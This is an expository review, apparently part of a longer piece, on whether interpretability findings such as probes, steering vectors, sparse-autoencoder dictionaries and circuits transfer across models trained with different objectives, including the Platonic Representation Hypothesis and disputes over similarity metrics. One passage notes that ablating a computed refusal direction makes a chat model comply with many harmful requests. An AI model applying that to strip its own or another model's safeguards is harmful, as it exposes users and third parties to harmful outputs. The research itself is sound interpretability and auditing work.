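# Do interpretability findings transfer across models trained with different objectives?

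## What it means for a finding to transfer

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internals. A network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called its activations. Researchers search these numbers for structure, such as a pattern that separates true sentences from false ones, or a few components that together copy a name from earlier in a text. They almost always find it in one particular model, which leaves open whether it holds in any other.

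Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the vast majority of mechanistic interpretability research has focused on three families of models: convolutional image models, BERT-style text models and GPT-style text models. These families differ in both design and training objective. Most of the image models were trained to name the object in a picture, BERT to fill in missing words, and GPT to predict the next word. The review treats whether findings transfer between families as an open question, though some researchers expect that they do. Their "universality hypothesis" holds that different networks learn similar features and circuits.

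The answer matters in practice to auditors, who have to judge whether a model is safe to use. Much of the published work is on small open models, but the models they audit are usually larger and newer, and have often gone through kinds of training that the small ones never had.

### Training objectives

A model's training objective is the quantity that its training improves. Developers usually write it as a loss, which measures how badly the model did on an example. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the loss.

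An image model trained with supervised labels assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of categories, and the loss penalises a low probability on the category that a person chose. Contrastive training uses pairs instead of categories, either two crops of the same picture or a picture and its caption. The loss penalises the model for placing the two items in a pair far apart in its activations or for placing unrelated items close together. Masked reconstruction hides part of the input, either patches of an image or (as in BERT) words of a text, and penalises errors in the model's prediction of the missing part.

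The GPT family and most chat models start from next-word prediction. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a text $x$ of $L$ tokens the loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x^i \mid x^1,\dots,x^{i-1}),$$

so the model pays for every token to which it gave a low probability, and it only ever has the text to the left to go on.

Masked diffusion turns masked reconstruction into a way of generating text. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained LLaDA, a model of this kind with 8 billion parameters. For each training text they draw a masking rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1, hide every token independently with probability $t$, and have the model predict all the hidden tokens at once. With $x_0$ for the original text, $x_t$ for the masked one and M for the mask, the loss is

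$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[x_t^i=\mathrm{M}]\,\log p(x_0^i\mid x_t)\right].$$

The factor $1/t$ keeps lightly masked texts from counting for less than heavily masked ones. Unlike BERT, which used one fixed masking rate, LLaDA trains at every rate, so it can start from a fully masked response and fill it in over several steps. Its loss is also an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, which next-word prediction minimises directly.

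A language model at this stage is called a base model, and all later training is post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the predictive loss but computes it only on the tokens of example responses, with the prompt as context. For LLaDA, Nie and colleagues did this by masking only response tokens.

Preference training uses judgements about which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those judgements and then train the language model towards responses that score well, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. A variant, ORPO, drops the frozen copy and adds the comparison to the supervised fine-tuning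 (SFT) loss.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the judge with an automatic test. The model attempts a maths problem or a program, a checker marks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. This objective need not constrain how the model reaches the answer. Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's output probabilities or, in a simpler version, to predict the next word in text that the teacher wrote.

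### Features, directions, probes, dictionaries and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, such as the language of a text or the truth of a statement. The model usually represents it as a direction, a vector in activation space along which the property varies. To find a direction for truth, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran LLaMA-2 models on short factual statements, such as ones that place a city in a country. They then subtracted the mean activation for the false statements from the mean for the true ones, giving $\theta=\mu^+-\mu^-$.

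A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from activations. To use the direction $\theta$ as a probe, one takes its dot product with the activations for a new statement and counts a high value as "true". Building a probe requires labelled examples, and a successful probe shows only that the activations correlate with the label. For example, in Marks and Tegmark's data, the truth of a plain city statement correlates at 0.85 with the probability that the largest LLaMA-2 model assigns to the text, so a probe built only on such statements might detect probability instead of truth. Inserting the word "not" changes the correlation to −0.63, which is why they included negated statements.

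Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE is a learned dictionary that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions $d_i$ out of a very large stock:

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat{x}=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training penalises the gap between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and the total size of the $f_i$, which leaves most of them at zero on any given input. In *Towards Universality*, for example, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) expanded activations of 768 numbers into 24,576 candidate features, many of which a person can describe in a phrase. A dictionary's reconstruction is imperfect even in the model it was trained on. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on GPT-4 in which the activations were replaced with the reconstruction from a 16-million-entry dictionary. The model then predicted text about as well as one with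 a tenth of its pre-training compute. A dictionary's score in a new model should therefore be compared with its score in the original model, not with a perfect score.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a particular task. The best-known example is the induction circuit in transformers, the standard design for language models. This circuit uses attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. One head passes each token's identity to the next position. A later head uses this information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

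### Telling a cause from a correlate

Researchers show that a component matters by interfering with it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes one way to do this, activation patching, which runs the model three times. The first run uses a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores the activations. The second uses a corrupted prompt that replaces the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. The third repeats the corrupted run but overwrites one component's activations with the stored ones. If this restores the answer "Paris", the component carries information that the answer depends on.

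Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. If the behaviour requires both A and B, restoring A alone achieves nothing, but breaking A alone destroys the behaviour. If either component is enough, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, and breaking A alone has no effect. Real models also contain backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the main ones, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. Two models with the same circuit but different amounts of backup could therefore give quite different results when a researcher disables the main heads.

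To steer a model, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the model's activations while it generates text, or ablates the direction by removing the activations' component along it. The standard example is refusal. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) computes a refusal direction as the difference between a chat model's mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Adding this direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, and ablating it makes the model comply with many harmful ones.

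An intervention can change a model's output without revealing the mechanism the model normally uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, discusses a construction by Makelov and colleagues in which the patched direction combines two parts. One part correlates with the concept but has no connection to the output, and the other is normally dormant but can affect the output. The patch therefore changes the answer through a pathway the model did not use before the intervention. Similarly, if a steering vector works in a second model, that is good evidence that it can influence the second model's output, but weaker evidence that the two models use the same mechanism.

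### Three grades of transfer

Direct transfer, the strictest grade, means that a vector, dictionary or circuit from one model works unchanged in another. It would save an auditor nearly all the work, since they could run a published probe on the new model's activations and check it with a modest set of test cases. But the two models need activation vectors of the same length, and each direction must have the same meaning in both. There is no reason to expect the directions to match in models that start from separate random weights. Circuits have a similar problem because, as Trott (2025) notes in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. In an example from Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, a researcher reports that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small model track noun phrases. If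 the model is retrained from a new random seed, those two heads are no more likely to track noun phrases than the others in that layer.

Transfer through a fitted map allows for a difference in coordinates between two models. Researchers run both models on the same prompts, fit a simple transformation from one model's activations to the other's, and use it to carry the finding across. Armstrong and colleagues did this for 11 chat models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, using ridge regression, a linear fit that discourages large coefficients. They measured recovery, which is the carried direction's effect as a share of the effect of the target model's own direction. With a map fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions, a carried refusal direction recovered 54% on average. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data raised this to 102%, while a map fitted only on school maths problems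 gave 2%. The map therefore works for the kinds of prompts it was fitted on, so an auditor has to know roughly which prompts a finding involves before fitting one.

At most, this grade of transfer saves labels, and sometimes it doesn't save even those. Armstrong and colleagues rebuilt the refusal direction inside the target from the same 32 prompts and recovered 97%, because a refusal direction only needs prompts labelled as harmful or harmless. Transfer was more useful for a direction that scores answers to school science questions by correctness, where it saved about 25 labelled questions. In either case the auditor needs the target's activations, which aren't available when developers offer a model only through an interface. The experiment also tested only directions and a linear probe, not dictionaries or circuits. All 11 models generate text from left to right, so the results provide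 little evidence about transfer between objectives as different as predicting image labels and predicting the next word.

Recurrence is a weaker form of transfer, in which the researcher studies the second model afresh and finds the same kind of feature or mechanism there. Wang and colleagues trained separate dictionaries on Pythia-160M, a small transformer, and on Mamba-130M, a model with a different architecture but the same training text. They ran a million tokens through both models and matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most. These correlations averaged 0.681, while random dictionaries would rarely reach about 0.2.

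"The same" is harder to define for circuits. Trott distinguishes five senses: two circuits may do the same job, emerge at the same point in training, sit at similar depths, connect to similar components, or occupy the same region of weight space. Circuits can match in one sense and differ in another. Trott measured heads that attend to the preceding token in four sizes of Pythia, with nine random seeds each. These heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps almost regardless of size and seed, but their position in the network varied much more.

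When a feature tends to recur across models, an auditor of a new model knows what to look for, which method found it before, and perhaps at what depth to start. The auditor still has to collect the labels or train the dictionary, and run the causal tests, on the new model. If the feature doesn't turn up, it may be absent, or the method may have missed it.

### Similar is not the same as interchangeable

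Much of the literature on this question compares two models' activations as a whole and reports a similarity score, without testing whether a particular finding about one model also holds for the other.

The usual score is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. Run both models on the same $n$ inputs. Let $X$ hold one model's activations and $Y$ the other's, with a row for each input, and subtract from each column its mean. Then

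$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator equals what one gets by taking the dot product of every pair of inputs in each model and comparing the two tables, so the score is high when inputs that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. It runs from 0 to 1, and rotating either space or rescaling it uniformly makes no difference.

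Nearest-neighbour overlap, the main measure in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), is more local. It is the fraction of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours in one model that are also among its $k$ nearest in the other, averaged over inputs. A score of 1 means that every input has the same $k$ nearest neighbours in both models. The score depends on which inputs are neighbours, but *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that it does not constrain the distances to them.

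Neither score implies direct transfer, and two dimensions are enough to see why. Suppose model A codes every true statement as $(1,0)$ and every false one as $(-1,0)$. Model B is A rotated by 90 degrees, so true statements sit at $(0,1)$ and false ones at $(0,-1)$. Take $n$ statements, half of them true. Then

$$X^{\top}X=\begin{pmatrix}n&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y^{\top}Y=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&n\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y^{\top}X=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\n&0\end{pmatrix},$$

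and CKA is $n^2/(n\cdot n)=1$, a perfect score. If the statements were scattered a little around these points, nearest-neighbour overlap would be 1 as well, because rotation preserves every distance. Yet A's truth probe is the vector $(1,0)$, and its dot product with $(0,1)$ and with $(0,-1)$ is zero. It gives every statement in B the same score. Steering B with A's vector would push along an axis that has nothing to do with truth.

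A researcher can also fit a map from A to B on paired activations, with no labels. The map sends $(1,0)$ in A to $(0,1)$ in B, so the probe becomes $(0,1)$ and separates B's statements perfectly. A researcher who ignored A and built a new probe in B would also find $(0,1)$. Direct transfer therefore fails here, but transfer through a map succeeds, and so does recurrence. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a similar result in practice, where a fitted rotation restores most of a dictionary's accuracy across nine small language models that differ only in random seed.

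The statements in the example vary along only one axis, so they don't determine where a map should send the other. If A kept a second feature on its vertical axis, a ridge map fitted on these statements would send that feature to zero. The maths-only map that carried 2% of refusal failed for the same reason. Armstrong and colleagues found an average CKA of 0.84 between their models at mid depth, but this high similarity did not prevent a map fitted on the wrong prompts from failing.

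Conversely, two models can have a low CKA even when their representations correspond exactly. Suppose both represent the same two independent yes-or-no features, but one stretches the second feature tenfold. A linear map converts each representation exactly into the other, yet their CKA is only 0.71. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that high linear CKA implies a good linear fit, but that exact correspondence doesn't guarantee any particular CKA.

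Raw similarity scores also depend on factors unrelated to what the models learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two unrelated sets of activations get a positive CKA that grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs, so wider models look more alike. Nearest-neighbour overlap has a chance level of $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours among $n$ inputs, or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs. Reporting the best match over all pairs of layers inflates either score further, and more so in deep models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić correct for these effects by repeatedly shuffling how inputs are paired across the two models, recomputing the score each time, and counting only the part of the original score that exceeds the shuffled results.

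### What else differs between two models

Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, its starting weights and its training data. The training objective is a fourth factor, and models with different objectives usually differ in the other three as well. When a finding doesn't transfer between two such models, any of the four factors could be the cause.

The natural comparison for LLaDA, a masked diffusion model, is LLaMA3 8B, a next-word predictor of the same size, but the two differ in more than their objective. LLaMA3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens and LLaDA on 2.3 trillion, from different texts, and the models have different vocabularies and attention layers. Nie and colleagues made a closer comparison at 1 billion parameters, training a masked diffusion model and a next-word predictor with the same architecture, data and settings. Even these two models differ in how they use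 context, because a next-word predictor must block each position from using the text to its right and a masked diffusion model does not.

Some of the measured difference between two models comes from the method used to compare them. Wang and colleagues report a score of 0.681 between Pythia and Mamba. In their controls, two Pythia models that differ only in random seed scored 0.725, and two dictionaries trained on the same model scored 0.806. Most of the shortfall from 1 between Pythia and Mamba therefore comes from the dictionaries and the seeds, not the architectures. A comparison between objectives needs the same controls to measure how much the objective contributes.

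A chat model starts from its base model's weights and usually keeps the architecture, so two models with very different objectives share nearly everything else. If a probe trained on the base model still works on the chat model after preference training, the new objective may also require the same feature, or training may have changed the original weights very little.

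## The view that findings carry over

A finding might carry over to a model trained with a different objective for several reasons, one of which is that the two models share weights. A stronger view is that shared weights aren't needed, because models that do well at demanding tasks end up with much the same internals, whatever their starting weights and training loss.

The universality hypothesis goes back to *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues about image classifiers. They called it speculative and supported it with a handful of features, such as curve detectors, that they had found in several well-known networks. They argued that researchers can hope for something like a periodic table of visual features if the hypothesis holds, but will have to concentrate on the few models that matter most to society if it fails. These networks were all trained to label photographs,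 so the examples don't show whether features carry over to models trained with a different objective.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose that networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their claim is about geometry (which inputs a model places close together), not circuits. If it is true, it supports the transfer of features and directions much more than that of mechanisms.

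Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that varied in architecture, objective and data, and found that the models that did well across many tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did. They also ran vision models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and language models on the captions, then measured how often an image and its caption had the same nearest neighbours in the two kinds of model. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the agreement reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

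### Why training might push models together

Huh and colleagues describe three pressures, and the main one is the number of tasks. Every task rules out some representations, so fewer representations can serve a thousand tasks than ten. A broad objective contains many tasks. Predicting the next word across the internet requires some arithmetic, geography and grammar, and masked reconstruction and contrastive training also pose many problems at once. On this argument, the form of the loss matters little as long as the loss is demanding enough. A narrow objective may not be demanding enough, and Huh and colleagues accept that a system built for a special purpose can rely on shortcuts unrelated to a general picture of the world. Much post-training is narrower than pre-training, although it starts from a model that pre-training has already shaped.

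The second pressure is capacity. If some representation is best for a given objective, two large networks can both reach it, while two small ones may be unable to express it and settle on different approximations. This would explain why agreement grows with size. When the objectives differ, however, the argument holds only if their best representations are nearly the same, which is the point in question.

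The third pressure is simplicity. Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks favour simple fits even without an explicit penalty on complexity, and that this bias strengthens with size. An argument for shared mechanisms depends heavily on this claim, because tasks constrain a model's outputs but not how it computes them. Without the bias, large networks could fit their data in needlessly complicated ways, and two networks could produce the same outputs through quite different internals.

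### What an ideal contrastive learner recovers

Huh and colleagues also work out what the models would converge on in one idealised case. In this case, the world consists of discrete events, and each event produces an image $x$ and a caption $y$, either of which uniquely identifies the event. $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that two images from nearby moments are $x_a$ and $x_b$.

A contrastive learner receives pairs of images. Positive pairs come from nearby moments, so they follow $P(x_a,x_b)$. Negative pairs consist of two images drawn independently, so they follow $P(x_a)P(x_b)$. The learner gives each image a vector $f(x)$ and has to tell the two kinds of pair apart using only the dot product of the vectors. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a pair is positive equal $P(x_a,x_b)/P(x_a)P(x_b)$ times a constant that depends on the mix of pairs. If the dot product serves as the log odds, the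 best possible learner therefore satisfies

$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b)=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+c_X .$$

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two images, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. If $x_a$ has probability 0.10 and $x_b$ has probability 0.05, they would occur together by chance with probability 0.005. If they occur together with probability 0.04, their PMI is $\log 8$. The derivation also assumes that the world is smooth enough for a suitable $f$ to exist, because not every table of numbers can be written as dot products of vectors.

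Now train a second learner on captions alone. Each caption stands for exactly one event, as each image does, so two captions occur together with the same probability as the two matching images. The second learner arrives at the same table of PMI values, with its own constant $c_Y$. The constants make no difference to distances, because

$$\lVert f(x_a)-f(x_b)\rVert^2=f(x_a)\cdot f(x_a)+f(x_b)\cdot f(x_b)-2f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b),$$

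which adds the constant twice and subtracts it twice. The two models therefore agree on the distance between every pair of events. A rotation or reflection, together with a shift, turns one set of vectors into the other, and a probe would transfer through that map without loss.

Real images and captions don't meet the derivation's assumption that each one identifies the underlying event. No picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example, and Huh and colleagues accept that two models can agree only as far as their inputs contain the same information. Another limitation matters more for transfer between objectives: the derivation varies the data, but both learners minimise the same loss.

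Shi, Han and colleagues changed the objective in *From Plato to Aristotle*, which compares two contrastive losses in the same kind of idealised world. One is InfoNCE, the standard loss, and the other is a spectral loss that penalises errors differently. With unlimited data, both learners put all distances in the same order, but where InfoNCE gives a squared distance $D$, the spectral loss gives $2(1-e^{-D/2t})$, where $t$ is a setting called the temperature. With $t=1$, squared distances of 1 and 4 become about 0.79 and 1.73. Every input keeps its nearest neighbours, but the geometry is different and CKA stays below 1. When Shi and colleagues trained small image networks with the two losses on 500,000 images, all 64 pairs of networks failed their test of agreement even on neighbours, although the losses are closely related.

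### Linear identifiability

A second theoretical argument covers next-word prediction directly. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, considered models of the form

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)} .$$

In a language model, $f(x)$ is the final activation vector for the text $x$, and $g(y)$ is the output vector of the candidate next word $y$. Image classifiers have the same form, with labels in place of words. Some contrastive models also have this form.

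Suppose that a second model, with $f'$ and $g'$, assigns the same probabilities for every $x$ and $y$. Compare each word with a fixed reference word $y_0$. The sum in the denominator cancels, which leaves

$$f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big)=f'(x)\cdot\big(g'(y)-g'(y_0)\big).$$

If the activation vectors have $d$ entries, choose $d$ words and stack their differences as the rows of two matrices, $G$ and $G'$. Then $Gf(x)=G'f'(x)$ for every text. If both matrices are invertible, it follows that

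$$f'(x)=A\,f(x),\qquad A=G'^{-1}G .$$

A single invertible linear map $A$ converts the first model's representation of any text into the second model's. Researchers fit this kind of map to transfer directions between models. A steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$ in the second model, while a probe $w$ becomes $(A^{-1})^{\top}w$. The two rules are the same when $A$ is a rotation or reflection, but not for linear maps in general.

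The invertibility condition requires diverse outputs. A language model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words can plausibly meet it, but a classifier with ten labels can't if its activations have hundreds of entries. Ten labels give at most nine independent differences, so the classifier's objective leaves most of the representation undetermined. The theorem also requires identical predictions, and as stated it gives no bound for predictions that are merely close. Models with different objectives usually don't make identical predictions. For example, a model that fills in a masked word using the text on both sides estimates different probabilities from one that uses only the text to the left, so the theorem doesn't relate the two. It also applies only to the final activations, whereas most probes and dictionaries use activations from the middle layers.

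Even when two models share an objective, training often guarantees only that a linear map relates their activations. Multiplying a model's activations by an invertible matrix and undoing the change in its output layer leaves its outputs the same. Shi and colleagues tested the effect of this freedom in linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress and reconstruct their input. Under plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of training runs agreed on distances or neighbours at any finite sample size. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, agreement became reliable from 4,096 samples upwards.

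*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of the middle layers of next-word predictors, based on artificial languages. These languages share abstract grammar rules but differ in their lower-level rules and words, so a sentence and its translation have the same higher-level structure. The ideal next-word predictor for such data works up from words to abstract symbols, then back down to the next word, so the shared structure should appear in the middle layers. As predicted, transformers trained separately on two of these languages placed translated sentences in similar neighbourhoods at mid depth and agreed less near the input and output.

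Similar neighbourhoods did not guarantee shared directions. A single model trained on both languages represented them in common coordinates only when its training data mixed the languages within sentences often enough. Otherwise, a probe fitted in one language would need refitting for the other. Doshi and colleagues leave other objectives, such as learning by comparing two views of an input, to future work.

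### Mechanisms that recur in next-word predictors

Several experiments examine features and circuits rather than geometry. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four simple tasks, such as completing a sentence about two people with the name that has appeared only once. The abilities and the types of attention head behind them emerged after similar amounts of training text in models of different sizes. Later in training, individual heads sometimes stopped contributing and others took over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. An auditor could therefore hope to reuse a description of the algorithm, but not a list of the heads that carry it out.

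Wang, Ge and colleagues, who matched features in Pythia and Mamba (see above), also compared circuits in the two architectures. Mamba has no attention heads. It reads text in order and carries information forward in an internal state. Yet they found an induction circuit in it with a structure analogous to the one in transformers. One small difference is that Mamba writes the information about a token into its state one position later. The finding recurs in a fairly strong sense, since the same procedure appeared in different kinds of components.

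Chen, Merullo and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) fitted affine maps, which are linear maps plus a shift, between smaller and larger language models, and used them to transfer probes, steering vectors and the weights of sparse autoencoders. The transferred probes and steering vectors recovered much of the performance of ones built in the target model. Starting the large model's sparse autoencoder from the small model's transferred weights could halve the compute needed to train it. Features for meaning and features for text structure transferred differently, so an average over all of an autoencoder's features can hide those that transfer poorly.

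These results show that a mechanism can persist across changes in size, training time and even architecture. But every model in them learned to predict the next word, so the experiments don't test whether mechanisms carry over when the objective changes. The Pythia models also share their training text. Most of the evidence from models with different objectives consists of similarity scores, so the case for this view depends on how far those scores can be trusted.

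### The calibration dispute

Raw similarity scores are inflated for wide and deep models, and larger models tend to be both. Gröger and colleagues therefore tested how much of the reported convergence remained after correcting for chance. They reused the 1,024 image–caption pairs to compare 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model.

Their correction uses the shuffled pairings introduced earlier. Let $s$ be the highest similarity over all pairs of layers. Each shuffle applies to every layer at once, and again only the highest score counts. Take a threshold $\tau$ that the shuffled scores exceed only about 5% of the time, and rescale:

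$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(0,\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right).$$

Calibration sets any score at or below the threshold to 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 against a threshold of 0.40, and a large model scores 0.60 against a threshold of 0.55. Their calibrated scores are 0.17 and 0.11, so the large model now scores lower than the small one.

Something similar happened with the real models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models' representations increasingly match in which inputs are neighbours, but not in the distances between them or in the layout of the whole space. They named this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Calibration mainly removed the growth of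 global similarity with scale, which is evidence against convergence but doesn't show that the models have no global structure in common.

The surviving agreement may be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a set of only 1,024 images, a picture's ten nearest neighbours can be quite unlike it, since the set contains nothing closer. When the set grew to 15 million images, the overlap between an image model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008, though it stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set. Both models placed a picture of a car near other cars, for example, but they differed on which cars were nearest. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words. The low overlap is mostly between models of different modalities. Pairs that both handle images or both handle text kept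 overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, including DINOv2 and CLIP, two image models with different objectives.

### Order, distance and direction

Papers from September and October 2026 dispute what the calibrated results mean. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that Gröger and colleagues compared measures that differ in two ways at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two properties, You and colleagues added a global measure that ignores distances. They built each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counted the links that two models' trees share. This overlap remained after calibration in all 204 combinations and generally rose with capability, much as neighbour overlap did.

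Next, they also required shared links to have similar lengths. Under a mild requirement, the neighbour and tree scores fell to 86% and 83% of their original values. Under a stricter one, which gives a link about 0.39 of its full weight if its length differs by 10%, they fell to 39% and 35%. This evidence suggests that the important contrast is between relations and distances, not between local and global structure. Shi and colleagues partly disagree, because a spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and they found that such links made up about 88% of the links the models shared. The tree measure therefore mostly repeats a local one. The remaining shared links still exceeded chance in nearly all cases, but they showed no established trend with model size.

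Shi and colleagues also challenge the calibration. For one pair of layers and $m$ inputs, they show that the average CKA after shuffling is

$$\frac{\sqrt{r_A r_B}}{m-1},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the effective numbers of dimensions that the two layers use. With 1,024 inputs and 100 effective dimensions on each side, chance gives about 0.10, and with 300 it gives about 0.29. When a researcher keeps only the best score over all layers, the threshold follows the layers with the most effective dimensions, which may not be the layers that match best. A growing threshold can then cancel a real trend.

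Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. Calibrating the best score reduced the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ, from 0.88 to 0.18 in OpenLLaMA, and from 0.68 to −0.85 in LLaMA-1. In Pythia it hardly changed, from 0.93 to 0.89. When they fixed the layer in advance, at mid depth or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right, since two of the families had only three sizes each, far too few to establish a trend. Leaving out a preprocessing step that caps extreme activations also reversed the trends of both CKA and neighbour overlap at mid depth in BLOOMZ, which makes the fixed-layer result less secure.

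The two sides disagree less than they appear to about the coarseness of neighbour agreement. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall in overlap at least partly to scale, because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger set lie closer to the input, and Koepke and colleagues say much the same. This finer comparison reduces agreement by different amounts for different models, and hardly at all when the models really agree. By Shi and colleagues' median slopes, a tenfold larger set reduces overlap by about 73% between vision and language models, by 38% between vision models, and by only 2% between Pythia models that differ in random seed.

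Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) defend convergence in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, using a measure closer to what interpretability researchers need. They tested whether the step from one input or concept to another points the same way in two models. For 44 vision and language models, they reduced the activations to a common number of dimensions, gave every dimension the same variance, and fitted one rotation per pair of models. They then compared steps such as the one from the average "cat" activation to the average "dog" activation. The average cosine between matching steps, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.91 for pairs of language models, 0.73 for pairs of vision models and 0.49 for mixed pairs. It was near zero for untrained networks.

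A truth or refusal direction is also a difference between two averages, so these figures are more direct evidence about transfer than neighbour overlap is. They support transfer through a fitted map, though this map is less restrictive than the word "rotation" suggests, because equalising the variances already stretches each space. The highest figure again comes from models pre-trained on the same objective, next-word prediction. The vision models, which had six kinds of pre-training, agreed less, but their data also differed. Shang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning lowers the agreement between steps, even while the similarity of individual inputs persists.

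In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) propose a proof of convergence that gives the training objective an even larger role. They study joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn by predicting the representation of one view of a scene from another view. According to the proof, JEPAs trained separately on different modalities learn the same representation up to a rotation if each pair of views comes from one scene. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) disputes a proof of this kind. Balestriero and LeCun's experiments are relevant whether or not the proof holds. Their method needed 1/42 as many training samples as next-word prediction to reach the same alignment on the same text. A text model of 109 million parameters trained this way aligned with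 image models better than any language model they tested, up to 72 billion parameters. Even if all objectives lead to the same representation, they approach it at very different rates, and the models an auditor examines will not have fully converged.

### What would settle the dispute

Researchers disagree partly because they mean different things by "the same representation". Two models can agree on which inputs are closest to each other but not on the distances between them, so a study that compares neighbours and one that compares distances can reach different conclusions and both be right. The relevant test for transfer is whether a probe or steering vector from one model works in the other after a fitted map converts it, including on kinds of prompt that were not used to fit the map.

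In an informative experiment, researchers would train several models for each objective on the same data and with the same architecture, changing only the random seed within each group. They would choose the layers, preprocessing and neighbourhood scale before looking at any results. They would then compare the scores with those of pairs that differ only in seed, as in the comparison of Pythia with Mamba, and with those of untrained networks. A shuffled baseline can't replace the untrained networks, because shuffling destroys the match between inputs, while two untrained networks with the same design still process matching inputs in similar ways. A score can therefore beat the shuffled baseline without reflecting anything the models learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), for example, reports a CKA of 0.864 for untrained language models and 0.612 for trained ones.

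If findings carried over as well between models trained with different objectives as between models that differ only in random seed, the universality view would hold for those findings and objectives. If they carried over less well, the difference would measure how much the objective contributes. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports less convergence among medical models that learn from labels, which is early evidence of such a difference for at least one objective.

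## The view that the objective shapes the mechanism

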